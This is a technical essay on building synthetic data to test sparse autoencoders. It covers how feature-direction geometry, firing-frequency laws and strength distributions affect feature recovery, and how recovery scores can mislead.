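Chance leaves some pairs closer than others, and gradient descent can reduce these overlaps before any data are generated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso minimise

Σ (fᵢ·fⱼ)² + λ Σ (‖fᵢ‖ − 1)²

where the left sum runs over all pairs of different features and the right one keeps the lengths near 1. SynthSAEBench takes 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003 and then rescales every direction to length 1. The paper notes that with many dimensions random directions are already nearly perpendicular, so the procedure has little left to do.

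A bound from frame theory, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how much arranging the directions can reduce their overlap. For N directions of length 1 in D dimensions, with N greater than D, the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions is at least N(N − D)/D. Random directions give N(N − 1)/D on average. Arranging them can therefore lower the mean squared cosine from 1/D to roughly 1/D − 1/N at best. In SynthSAEBench, this would lower the typical cosine only from 0.0361 to 0.0352.

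The gain can be large in a small test. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the typical cosine can fall from 0.32 to 0.23, and with 10 features it can fall to zero. The possible relative gain depends on the ratio D/N rather than on D alone. Small tests benefit more because they usually have few features per dimension and their overlaps are large to begin with.

The loss does not always separate close pairs, a weakness that matters most in small spaces. For example, four directions spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane give a sum of squared cosines of 4. Two identical directions pointing right and two pointing up also give 4, although no SAE could tell the duplicates apart. A designer who needs to rule out close pairs can use the fourth power of the cosine instead, which gives 2 for the evenly spaced directions and 4 for the duplicates.

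Optimally placed directions can have a much lower mean maximum cosine than random ones at practical sizes, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim the two would be essentially the same. In 1,024 dimensions, for example, a designer can combine the coordinate axes with the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. Scaled to length 1, each row has entries of 1/32 or −1/32, so every axis has an absolute cosine of 0.031 with every row. All other pairs are perpendicular. These 2,048 directions have a mean maximum cosine of 0.031, compared with about 0.11 for random ones. Constructions from coding theory extend the set to more than 500,000 directions without raising the maximum cosine. A designer can build such an arrangement directly, though a hundred steps of gradient descent will not find it.

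### Even arrangements and the Welch bound

The Welch bound limits how far apart the closest pair can be:

largest |fᵢ·fⱼ| ≥ √((N − D) / (D(N − 1)))

A dictionary reaches this limit only if it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning that all its pairs have the same absolute cosine and its directions cover every dimension equally. The three directions in the worked example, spaced 120 degrees apart, form one. Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of N and D, and never with more than D(D + 1)/2 directions. Any dictionary that covers every dimension equally is a tight frame, and it has the smallest possible sum of squared cosines even if some of its pairs are much closer than others.

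A regular pentagon is tight but not equiangular. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). The Welch bound for five directions in a plane is 0.61, which no arrangement reaches.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found pentagons and other regular shapes in small trained networks and introduced two measures to describe them. Dimensions per feature is D divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all directions. When every direction has length 1, it is simply D/N, the inverse of the expansion ratio, so it says nothing about arrangement. Their other measure, feature dimensionality, describes each feature separately. For directions of length 1 it is

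dimensionality of feature i = 1 / Σⱼ (fᵢ·fⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and overlap reduces it.

| Arrangement | N | D | Cosines between different features | Welch bound | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 3/4 |
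| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 0.61 | 2/5 |
| Random directions, SynthSAEBench size | 16,384 | 768 | typical size 0.036 | 0.035 | about 0.045 |

The features' dimensionalities add up to at most D, and tight frames reach this maximum when their features share the dimensions equally. For the random directions in the table, the sum is about 734 out of a possible 768, so they already use the space almost evenly.

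Dimensionality is useful for describing a dictionary, but it omits the signs of the cosines, because it squares them, and doesn't show whether a feature's overlap comes from one neighbour or many. Both affect an SAE. For example, a feature with one exact opposite has the same dimensionality as a feature with a hundred neighbours at a cosine of 0.1.

### Groups in separate subspaces

Small shapes can be combined into a large dictionary by giving each shape its own set of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Features interfere only with others in their own group. Elhage and colleagues observed the same arrangement in trained networks and noted that it is called a tegum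 product in geometry.

You can build a geometric arrangement by drawing a random set of D perpendicular directions, splitting it into blocks and placing one shape in each block. Random perpendicular directions are better than the coordinate axes here because common training algorithms such as Adam adjust each coordinate separately, which could make features along the axes easier or harder to learn for reasons unrelated to overlap.

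After rotation, the groups are no longer visible in the coordinates of the feature directions. Ivanov and colleagues recover them from the matrix FFᵀ, where the columns of F are the feature directions. Reordering the features does not change this matrix, and rotating the dictionary does not change its eigenvalues. In the five-feature example, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, since three features share two dimensions and two features share one. For a tight frame, all D eigenvalues equal N/D. Comparing the eigenvalues with their expected values is a quick way to test whether the generator has built the intended arrangement.

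The blocks can also hold random directions. Suppose we divide the 768 dimensions of a SynthSAEBench-sized dictionary into 24 blocks of 32 and draw about 683 random features in each. A feature then overlaps only with others in its block, with a typical cosine of 1/√32, or 0.18. The expected sum of its squared cosines stays at about 21, because it overlaps with about 1/24 as many features but the expected squared cosine with each is 24 times larger. But its nearest neighbour is much closer, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.55, compared with 0.15 without blocks.

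### Clusters of similar directions

Related features may have similar directions, and a designer can imitate this by giving each cluster c a shared direction v_c:

fᵢ = √ρ v_c + √(1 − ρ) uᵢ, rescaled to length 1

Here uᵢ is a random direction drawn separately for each feature, and ρ is approximately the cosine between two features in the same cluster. When ρ = 0, the dictionary is random.

Clustering can bring each feature's nearest neighbour much closer while barely changing its average overlap with the other features. If we arrange the 16,384 features in clusters of eight with ρ = 0.6, the mean maximum cosine rises from 0.15 to slightly more than 0.6. Each feature gains only seven close neighbours, so its sum of squared cosines rises by about 12%. If all features fire independently and equally often, the standard deviation of the interference in a plain dot product rises by only about 6%.

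### How the arrangement changes the difficulty

Most measures of overlap use squared or absolute cosines, which discard the sign, but the sign matters when an SAE's latents cannot be negative. In the worked example, ReLU removed the negative readings when one feature fired alone. Elhage and colleagues call this negative interference "free". A positive cosine leaves a false positive reading, which the SAE can suppress only with a threshold or a negative offset. The threshold must be higher when the interfering feature is stronger, and an offset makes correct readings too small.

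Reversing one direction of the triangle puts the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Every pair still has an absolute cosine of 0.5, so the Welch bound, the mean maximum cosine and the dimensionalities do not change. But ReLU no longer gives exact readings when the feature at 60 degrees fires alone, because the other two features get false readings of half its strength. Worse, when the outer two features fire together at strength 1, they add up to exactly the middle one, so the sparser explanation of that activation, the middle feature alone, is wrong.

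The advantage of negative overlap disappears when features fire together. Two antipodal features of equal strength cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate that if both fire independently with probability p and strength 1, a ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains only half at any p. In a pentagon, two features 144 degrees apart that both fire at strength 1 add up to the same vector as the feature between them firing at strength 0.62.

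These advantages also depend on strengths being non-negative. If strengths are equally likely to be negative or positive, reversing a direction changes nothing, so an antipodal pair is effectively one direction, and no method can separate its two coefficients. Designers who use the zero-mean Bernoulli-Gaussian model should therefore leave out antipodal pairs.

It also matters whether overlap comes from a few close features or many distant ones. In a random dictionary the size of SynthSAEBench's, the closest of the 134 million pairs has an absolute cosine of about 0.21. Shi and colleagues give a worst-case bound: if at most k features are active with strengths no greater than 1, interference cannot exceed k times the largest cosine. For 34 active features the bound is about 7, which is far too loose to predict typical interference, because the standard deviation at strength 1 is only 0.21.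 The errors of a random dictionary come from many small terms that mostly cancel, so the average cosine predicts them much better than the largest one.

The opposite holds in a crowded group. In the dictionary with 24 blocks, the variance of the interference is the same as before, but its distribution differs. If 34 features fire on average, independently and equally often, a feature has no active neighbour in its block, and therefore no interference, in about 24% of samples. In the remaining samples, a few larger errors replace the many small ones. This difference doesn't show in the average, so it makes sense to report the typical cosine, the mean maximum cosine and a histogram of the signed cosines.

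Close directions matter less if the features never fire together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduced the Matching Pursuit SAE, argues that a learned dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they are not active on the same input. The same directions can therefore give an easy or a hard test, depending on which features fire together.

### Scores that fail on arranged dictionaries

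The mean correlation coefficient and the best-cosine score both use absolute cosines, so a learned direction scores the same against a feature f and its antipode −f. If the dictionary contains both and an SAE learns f twice, the one-to-one pairing can match one copy to f and the other to −f, each with an absolute cosine of 1. The SAE then gets a perfect score for both features although it never detects −f.

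F1 may not expose the error. When absolute cosines decide which feature a latent should detect, both copies are tied between f and −f. If the program breaks ties by list order and f comes first, both copies are assigned to f and can have an F1 of 1. Uniqueness would then drop to one half and reveal the duplicate. If rounding errors break the tie differently for the two copies, uniqueness is perfect, but the copy assigned to −f has a very low F1.

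The problem also affects directions that are only roughly opposite. In a pentagon, a latent along feature 1 has an absolute cosine of 0.81 with features 3 and 4, as does a latent along feature 2 with features 4 and 5. If recovery requires only an absolute cosine above 0.8, these two latents count as recovering all five features. Signed cosines give the correct count of two. When strengths and latents are never negative, the designer should therefore use signed cosines both to choose the pairs and to compute the score.

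Clusters cause a related problem that signed cosines don't solve. In a cluster of eight features with ρ = 0.6, the average direction has a cosine of 0.81 with every member. A single latent that merges all eight features would pass a 0.8 threshold for each, and eight copies of it would pass even with one-to-one pairing. The threshold should be well above the merged latent's cosine, and the designer should confirm with F1 that different latents respond to different members.

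Random dictionaries with many dimensions largely avoid both problems, because no two features point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. A designer may therefore need to change scores that work on SynthSAEBench before applying them to an arranged dictionary.

### Experiments on random and structured dictionaries

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared SAEs trained on random directions with SAEs trained on polygons, antipodal pairs or separate subspaces while keeping the other settings equal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws its directions uniformly at random, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that they do not model complex feature geometry beyond overlap.

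The closest comparison is in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the cluster formula above to a single cluster of all 1,024 features, in 256 dimensions with 16 active features. With ρ = 0, every SAE design tested performed well. With ρ = 0.9 and the same sparsity and noise, standard designs became unstable, and the paper reports that starvation eliminated more than 95% of the learned dictionary at typical sparsity levels. The paper's own design, AEN-SAE, reduced the problem.

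This is good evidence that strongly overlapping directions can break standard SAEs, but weaker evidence about the effect of arrangement, because raising ρ also increases the amount of overlap. A feature's sum of squared cosines with the others rises from about 4 to more than 800. About 90% of each direction's squared length then lies along one direction that all features share, and the part that distinguishes a feature from the rest shrinks to a length of 0.32. The SAE needs this distinguishing part, and noise of the same size is now about three times larger relative to it. The shared direction also has a cosine of 0.95 with every feature, so a high cosine in this test would not prove that the SAE had recovered a feature.

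*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) offers some evidence on how local crowding affects recovery. Its dictionary has 10 short waveforms that can occur at different positions in a longer signal. Shifted copies of one waveform have cosines of up to 0.98, while different waveforms have cosines of up to 0.31. The average cosine between learned and true waveforms was between 0.82 and 0.94 when few were active within the same stretch of signal, and it fell to 0.56 when about five were. For the same number of active copies per stretch, adding positions reduced recovery more than adding waveforms did. The paper attributes this to the greater similarity of shifted copies, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary similarity on its own.

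The dictionary with 24 blocks would allow a cleaner comparison because it has the same N, D, k and expected squared overlap as a random dictionary. Independent features with equal firing probabilities also give the same interference variance in both. If an SAE did worse on the block dictionary, the likely causes would be its closer neighbours and more uneven interference. Spacing the directions more evenly within each block would then help to separate these two causes.

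## Choosing how often each feature fires

The interference formulas above mostly assume that all features fire equally often. Many generators instead make a few features common and most rare, because concept frequencies in natural data tend to follow power laws, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note. This choice can determine which features an SAE learns, even when N, D and k stay the same.

### Four laws and the k that each one gives

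A generator needs a firing probability pᵢ for every feature, and these probabilities sum to k. In the table, features are numbered from most to least frequent.

| Law | Probability of feature i | k |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | p | Np |
| Exponential decay | Cλⁱ, with λ slightly below 1 | Cλ(1 − λᴺ)/(1 − λ) |
| Power law, or Zipf law | C/i^β | C·H, where H is the sum of 1/i^β over all features |
| Log-uniform | 10ᵘ, with u drawn uniformly between a and b | about N(10ᵇ − 10ᵃ)/((b − a) ln 10) |

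For the first three laws, the designer picks k and solves for p or C. A log-uniform law has no such constant, so the designer shifts a and b together until k reaches the intended value. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a = −5.5 and b = −1.2 with 3,200 features, which gives an expected k of 20.4. Because the probabilities are random, k varies between dictionaries with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The sum of the probabilities actually drawn is therefore a better target for an SAE's L0 than the expected k.

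Exponential decay and the log-uniform law are almost the same. Under exponential decay, the logarithm of pᵢ falls by the same amount from each feature to the next, so the logarithms are evenly spread, as they are on average in a log-uniform draw. For the most frequent feature to fire R times as often as the rarest, λ must be R^(−1/(N−1)). The log-uniform law in *Sanity Checks* has an R of about 20,000, which is equivalent to λ = 0.997.

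The right λ therefore depends on N. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren et al., 2024) uses λ = 0.99 with 512 features, on a dataset modelled on one by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022). These values give R = 170. If the features fired independently with k = 36, their probabilities would range from 0.36 to 0.002. With 3,200 features, the same λ would give an R of about 10¹⁴, and most features would never fire.

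A generator can also fail to follow the law because of how it uses its probabilities. Marks and colleagues split their features into 12 groups of neighbouring ranks so that features in a group fire together. As they describe the procedure, each sample picks one group at random and then three features within it, with the decaying probabilities as weights. Every group is then equally likely, and the weights only affect the choice among the 42 or 43 features in a group, where they differ by a factor of about 1.5, so the 170-fold range across all features almost disappears. The description also implies 3 active features per sample, but the paper reports 36, which would fit three features from each of the 12 groups. Even then, all groups would fire equally often, so the long tail would still be missing. Counting how often each feature fires in a batch of generated samples reveals this kind of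 problem.

### The ceiling on a power law

A steep power law can easily give probabilities above 1. The most frequent feature has probability C = k/H, so the law works unchanged only if k is at most H. With β = 1, H is about ln N + 0.58, which is 8.6 for 3,072 features. Setting k = 60 would then give the most frequent feature a probability of 7. Adding features hardly helps, since H is only 14.4 for a million of them. An exponent of 0.5 allows a much larger k, because H is then about 2√N − 1.46, or 109 for 3,072 features.

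Choi and colleagues choose C as if probabilities had no upper limit, then clip every probability above 1 to 1. With 3,072 features and β = 1, six features fire in every sample, and k falls from the intended 60 to about 49. With 12,288 features, k falls to about 51. At β = 0.7, clipping affects only one or two features and k stays above 59, and at β = 0.5 clipping has no effect.

Features that always fire are poor test material. Their average contribution is a constant, which the SAE's offset can reproduce without any latent, and only the variation in their strengths remains to be learned. There are better ways to build a steep law:

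- **Cap the probabilities and solve for C again.** With a cap of 0.4, C = 10.4 restores k = 60 for 3,072 features and β = 1. The 26 most frequent features then all fire with probability 0.4.
- **Flatten the start of the curve.** The law C/(i + q) has the same tail as C/i, but falls more slowly at first. With q = 32 and C = 13.2, the probabilities start at 0.4 and again sum to 60.
- **Fix the number of active features in each sample.** The generator draws a whole set of active features at once, with a probability proportional to the product of their weights.

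*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes the last approach, with exactly 8 active features in 512 dimensions and exponents from 0.8 to 2.4. No probability can exceed 1 at any exponent, but the power law describes the weights rather than how often features fire. At an exponent of 2.4, the first feature has 74 times the weight of the sixth, but by a rough calculation it fires only about twice as often, in about 99% of samples compared with about half. Exponents from this generator are therefore not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues.

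### How SynthSAEBench arrives at 34 active features

SynthSAEBench uses an exponent of 0.5, a highest firing probability of 0.4 and a lowest of 0.0005. A plain power law can't meet all three conditions, because with 16,384 features, 1/√i falls by a factor of 128 from the first feature to the last, while the two probabilities differ by a factor of 800.

Neither the paper nor the documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso spells out the rescaling, but the obvious candidate is to stretch the curve linearly between the two ends:

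pᵢ = 0.0005 + 0.3995 × (1/√i − 1/128) / (1 − 1/128)

These probabilities add up to 59, but the documentation gives a total of 34. The difference comes from the benchmark's hierarchy. At most one of a parent's four children can fire at a time, and only when the parent fires, so their combined firing rate can't exceed the parent's, even though the law often assigns them a higher total. The generator raises the children's sampling probabilities to compensate for the hierarchy, but this can't lift their combined rate above the parent's.

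If the ranks fill the trees level by level, the expected numbers of active features are as follows, ignoring the benchmark's weak random correlations.

| Features | Ranks | Sum of probabilities under the law | Expected number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 1 to 128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Children | 129 to 640 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Grandchildren | 641 to 2,688 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 2,689 to 10,880 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
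| Features outside the trees | 10,881 to 16,384 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All | | 59 | 34 |

The same calculation gives 25 active features among the 4,096 highest ranks, which also matches the documentation, so the linear rescaling is very likely correct.

Features at the lowest level of the trees fire only about a third as often as the law specifies, and the order of the frequencies changes too. By this calculation, the feature at rank 10,880, the last one inside a tree, fires with a probability of about 0.00045, and the next feature, which is outside the trees, fires almost three times as often. Anyone who adds a hierarchy to a generator should therefore measure k and the firing rates from samples and use the measured values.

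### Equal and log-uniform probabilities in the same test

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, also provides the most direct comparison of two frequency laws, in the experiment described earlier. Features fired independently in both versions of the data. In one version every feature fired with probability 0.00625, and in the other the probabilities followed the log-uniform law above, from 0.063 down to 0.000003. Both versions had about 20 active features per sample, and the SAEs matched the data in size and L0.

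| SAE | Equal probabilities: features recovered | Log-uniform: features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal probabilities, the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance. With log-uniform probabilities, all four designs explained about 71% and recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more mid-frequency features than the other failing designs, but missed some of the most frequent.

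Arithmetic explains much of how an SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still reconstruct the data fairly well. Under a log-uniform law spanning 4.3 powers of ten, the most frequent share q of the features supplies about

1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all firings. For q = 8%, this is 55%. An SAE that reproduced exactly these features and ignored the rest would explain about 54% of the variance, because each feature's contribution to the variance is nearly proportional to how often it fires. The remaining 17 percentage points must come from latents that match no single feature closely but still help with reconstruction. In a space of only 100 dimensions, such latents are easy to find.

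The same calculation for TopK uses the most frequent 43% of the features, which supply 98.6% of the firings. Missing directions can therefore account for only a small part of its error, even though its explained variance was also about 71%. The rest must come mainly from choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values, which is plausible with an interference of 0.45. Autoencoders with the same explained variance can therefore fail in very different ways.

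This arithmetic does not explain the failures when all features fire with equal probability. In that case, 8% of the features supply only 8% of the firings, so an SAE gains nothing by concentrating on a few of them, yet BatchTopK still recovered almost nothing. The arithmetic also does not explain why TopK found five or six times as many features as the other designs in the same log-uniform data. The paper suggests that a strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative representations. This could apply to both versions, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

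The log-uniform law also helped the three failing designs, which went from almost no recovered features to several hundred. It hurt only TopK, which had succeeded with equal probabilities. Someone who ran only the log-uniform version might blame rare features for all the poor results. The equal-probability version is a useful control because it shows that three of the designs already had another problem.

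Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, with L0 values of 20 and 100. TopK again scored highest, with a mean best cosine of 0.64 and 0.83, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the others. This seems to contradict the benchmark's own results, in which Matryoshka SAEs recover directions best. But if these scores average over all 16,384 features, the TopK SAEs were probably wider than the 4,096 latents the benchmark recommends, because an SAE of that width could not score much above 0.5 even by merging features in groups of four. In that case, the two rankings are not directly comparable.

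### Power laws of increasing steepness

Choi and colleagues test 16 combinations of exponent and number of features. They assign the ranks to features at random and let features fire independently, so the exponent changes firing frequencies without adding correlations. The table shows the mean cosine after one-to-one matching for TopK, with the ReLU values in brackets.

| Exponent β | N = 3,072 | N = 6,144 | N = 9,216 | N = 12,288 |
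|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal) | 0.98 (0.98) | 0.81 (0.97) | 0.23 (0.78) | 0.18 (0.37) |
| 0.5 | 0.94 (0.97) | 0.80 (0.90) | 0.46 (0.51) | 0.30 (0.44) |
| 0.7 | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.70 (0.37) | 0.51 (0.36) | 0.35 (0.27) |
| 1.0 | 0.76 (0.33) | 0.55 (0.16) | 0.45 (0.18) | 0.36 (0.17) |

The paper summarises its results as a sharp decline in recovery as dictionaries grow and frequencies become more unequal. For TopK, this holds only in the two smaller dictionaries. In the two larger ones, where TopK fails with equal probabilities, unequal frequencies roughly double its score. *Sanity Checks* also shows that unequal frequencies make an otherwise successful SAE miss rare features but help an otherwise failing SAE recover some frequent ones.

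A possible reason is that the SAE can learn the frequent features first, which leaves less unexplained interference to obscure the others. With 9,216 features and an exponent of 1, about 10% of the features fire more often than they would under equal probabilities, and together they account for about 72% of all firings. When all features are equally common, none stands out for the SAE to learn first. This explanation is untested. Clipping lowers k, but that can't be the main cause, because the score at N = 9,216 already doubles at an exponent of 0.5, where clipping has no effect.

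The row for an exponent of 1 should be read with some caution. The L0 values that Choi and colleagues tried for TopK were all above the actual k of about 50. The ReLU SAEs had a worse problem. Their explained variance was negative at all four sizes, which means they reconstructed the data less well than a constant equal to the average activation would. Their low cosines may therefore be due as much to a badly working penalty or encoder as to the rarity of the features.

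The encoder also causes part of TopK's error. Choi and colleagues froze each learned dictionary and searched for better coefficients for each sample. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 1, this raised TopK's explained variance from 0.39 to 0.57. But better coefficients cannot recover directions that the dictionary lacks, and in the largest dictionary explained variance rose only from 0.14 to 0.20.

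ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations, so the training data contained enough information to recover the rare features even in the hardest case.

In the SynthSAEBench test described earlier, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered every firing probability by the same factor, so the frequencies kept their proportions and only k changed. Matryoshka SAEs stayed best at recovering features and Matching Pursuit SAEs at reconstruction. This shows that the ranking is stable when activations become sparser, but not how it depends on how unequal the frequencies are. To test that, a designer would vary the exponent and adjust the scale to hold k fixed, preferably without the hierarchy, which distorts the frequencies.

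### How many samples a rare feature needs

A feature with probability p fires about Sp times in S samples. To give the rarest feature n firings, the designer needs

S = n / p_min

samples, where p_min is the lowest firing probability. The requirement varies enormously between published laws.

| Test | p_min | Firings of the rarest feature per million samples | Samples for 10,000 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
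| *Sanity Checks*, equal | 0.00625 | 6,250 | 1.6 million |
| *Sanity Checks*, log-uniform | 0.0000032 | 3 | 3.2 billion |
| Choi and colleagues, N = 12,288, β = 0 | 0.0049 | 4,900 | 2 million |
| Choi and colleagues, N = 12,288, β = 1 | 0.00049 | 490 | 20 million |
| SynthSAEBench, lowest base probability | 0.0005 | 500 | 20 million |

These are averages, so a feature expected to fire three times in a data set has about a 5% chance of never firing, in which case no method could find it.

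The averaging calculation from the discussion of dictionary size gives a lower limit for n. By that calculation, a cosine of c with the feature's direction takes about

n = k c² / (1 − c²)

firings. For k = 20, a cosine of 0.95 takes about 190 firings and one of 0.99 about 1,000. Under the log-uniform law, 190 firings of the rarest feature already require about 60 million samples. *Sanity Checks* does not state how many samples its synthetic runs used. We therefore can't tell whether the SAEs missed the rarest features because they hardly ever saw them or because training favoured the frequent ones.

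An SAE needs more firings than this limit, because the calculation assumes we know which samples contain the feature. No published formula predicts how many more it needs. The practical test is to train once with S samples and once with 4S, then compare the scores for the rare features. If the scores are better with 4S, the first run was too short to show what the SAE can do.

Repeating a fixed pool of samples gives the SAE more updates but no new examples. Fresh samples are better when the generator is fast enough, as it is for all of these laws except the log-uniform. Under that law, giving the rarest feature the 100,000 firings that SynthSAEBench's standard training provides would take about 32 billion samples, or 15 to 30 hours of generation at the speeds that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured. Raising p_min to 0.0001 cuts this to a billion samples and still leaves a 630-fold range of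 frequencies.

Loss terms that reactivate dead latents can also act on latents that correctly detect rare features, because these terms treat any latent as dead if it has not fired for a certain number of samples. The chance that a feature with probability p does not fire in W samples is about e^(−pW), so a window of 5/p_min samples, where p_min is the probability of the rarest feature, keeps this chance below 1%. That is 10,000 samples for a probability of 0.0005, but 1.6 million for the rarest feature in the log-uniform test.

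### Reporting recovery by frequency band

When features fire at unequal frequencies, average recovery depends heavily on how the features are weighted. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent 43% of features in the log-uniform test, counting every feature equally gives a recovery of 43%, which is the share of the dictionary the SAE found. Counting every firing equally gives 98.6%, which describes how much of a typical sample the SAE could describe. Neither average shows how frequent a feature must be for the SAE to recover it.

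As described earlier, different sets of matches can give the same average cosine. With 9,216 features and an exponent of 1, TopK's average of 0.45 could mean that it matches 38% of the features at 0.95 and the rest at chance level, about 0.14, or that its match for every feature is mediocre. Rare features would be the problem only in the first case.

Splitting the features into bands by frequency and scoring each band separately resolves this. Five bands of 640 features each look like this for the log-uniform law:

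| Band | Firing probability | Share of all firings | Firings of the band's rarest feature in 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent fifth | 0.063 to 0.0087 | 86% | 87,000 |
| Second | 0.0087 to 0.0012 | 12% | 12,000 |
| Third | 0.0012 to 0.00017 | 1.6% | 1,700 |
| Fourth | 0.00017 to 0.000023 | 0.2% | 230 |
| Rarest fifth | 0.000023 to 0.000003 | 0.03% | 32 |

Recovering the most frequent 43% means finding the first two bands and a small part of the third.

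*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports its results this way for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, giving the share of features with a matched cosine above 0.8 and the F1 for each fifth of the features. The recipes it tests for reviving inactive latents improved results even for the rarest features, which an overall average would not have shown. The paper's own method, BeFOND, scored highest in every band, but the recipes had different target sparsities and the comparison by band used only one random seed.

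That paper sorts features by their frequency in 500,000 samples. This works well if the rarest features have a probability near 0.0005, because each fires about 250 times. In the log-uniform test, the rarest would fire only once or twice, so the order within the last band would be mostly random. If features fire independently, a designer can sort by the planted probabilities instead. With a hierarchy, the actual frequencies differ from the planted ones, so the designer needs a larger sample.

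F1 needs a large evaluation set for the same reason. If the true recall is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 with 30 firings and about 0.007 with 3,000. The cosine between the learned and true directions has no such sampling error, so it is the safer score for the rarest band.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a related summary called the recovered prefix. The paper sorts the features by weight and estimates how far down the list the SAE recovers them, counting a feature as recovered if some latent has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. This compact summary suits SAEs that learn features roughly in order of frequency. It would describe the Matryoshka SAE in *Sanity Checks* badly, because that SAE missed some of the most frequent features while finding rarer ones.

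Bands also help in judging an SAE that has fewer latents than the data has features. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features its own latent. At best, it could cover the 4,096 highest-ranked features, which supply about 25 of the 34 firings in an average sample, or 74%. A low score in the rarest bands is therefore unavoidable and is weak evidence about the design, but a low score among the frequent features is a real failure.

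## Choosing how strongly features fire and how much noise to add

A feature that fires often enough to be learned can still be hard to detect if many of its firings are too weak to stand out from interference. The most important property of a distribution of firing strengths is therefore how much of its probability lies near zero. Added noise also makes the measured strengths less accurate, but it affects reconstruction differently from interference.

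### The distributions in use

The simplest choice is to give every active feature the same strength. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a strength of 1/√s for s active features, which keeps the typical length of the activations the same for any s. Most other generators draw a new strength each time a feature fires. Elhage and colleagues draw it uniformly between 0 and 1 in their toy models. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) adds an exponentially distributed amount to a fixed minimum. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds 0.5 to the absolute value of a standard normal draw.

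The table compares these with the distributions in tests described earlier. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Distribution | Strength of a firing | Where it is used | Firings below half the mean | Interference relative to equal strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/√s | *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rectified Gaussian | max(0, μᵢ + σᵢ·N(0,1)), with μᵢ from 5 to 4 and σᵢ about 0.6 on average | SynthSAEBench | under 1% | 1.01 |
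| Uniform on [1, 2] | 1 + U(0,1) | MAIS-O43 | 0% | 1.02 |
| Log-normal | exp(σ·N(0,1)), with σ = 0.25 or 0.5 | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.4% or 13% | 1.03 or 1.13 |
| Shifted half-normal | 0.5 + \|N(0,1)\| | *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 12% | 1.10 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | U(0,1) | toy models of Elhage and colleagues | 25% | 1.15 |
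| Shifted exponential | c_min + Exp(β), where β is the mean of the exponential part | Linear Representation Bench, Tang and colleagues | 0% to 39% | 1.00 to 1.41 |

The last column is √(1 + (spread/mean)²), where the spread is the standard deviation of the strengths. It compares distributions with the same mean. It rises with the spread because interference depends on the mean of the squared strengths.

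The log-normal row has two sets of values because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* writes the distribution as Log-Normal(0, 0.25), where 0.25 could be either the standard deviation or the variance of the logarithm. NumPy and PyTorch both take the standard deviation, so 0.25 is probably the standard deviation if the number was copied from the code. If it is the variance, about thirty times as many firings fall below half the mean.

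The shifted exponential can be easy or hard depending on its two parameters, c_min and β. No firing falls below half the mean if c_min is at least β, but 39% do if c_min = 0, as the table shows. Tang and colleagues list neither parameter in their benchmark's default settings, so readers can't tell how many weak firings the benchmark contains.

### How many firings interference hides

In a setup close to SynthSAEBench's, with D = 768 dimensions and k = 34 active features of mean strength 4.5, the interference is about √(k/D) × 4.5 ≈ 0.95. A typical firing is therefore almost five times as strong as the interference.

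A larger spread changes this in two ways. The Gaussian extends further below zero, and rectification turns every negative draw into a strength of exactly zero. The strongest firings also become stronger, which raises the interference for all the other features. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ before rectification, the mean squared strength is

E[c²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ)

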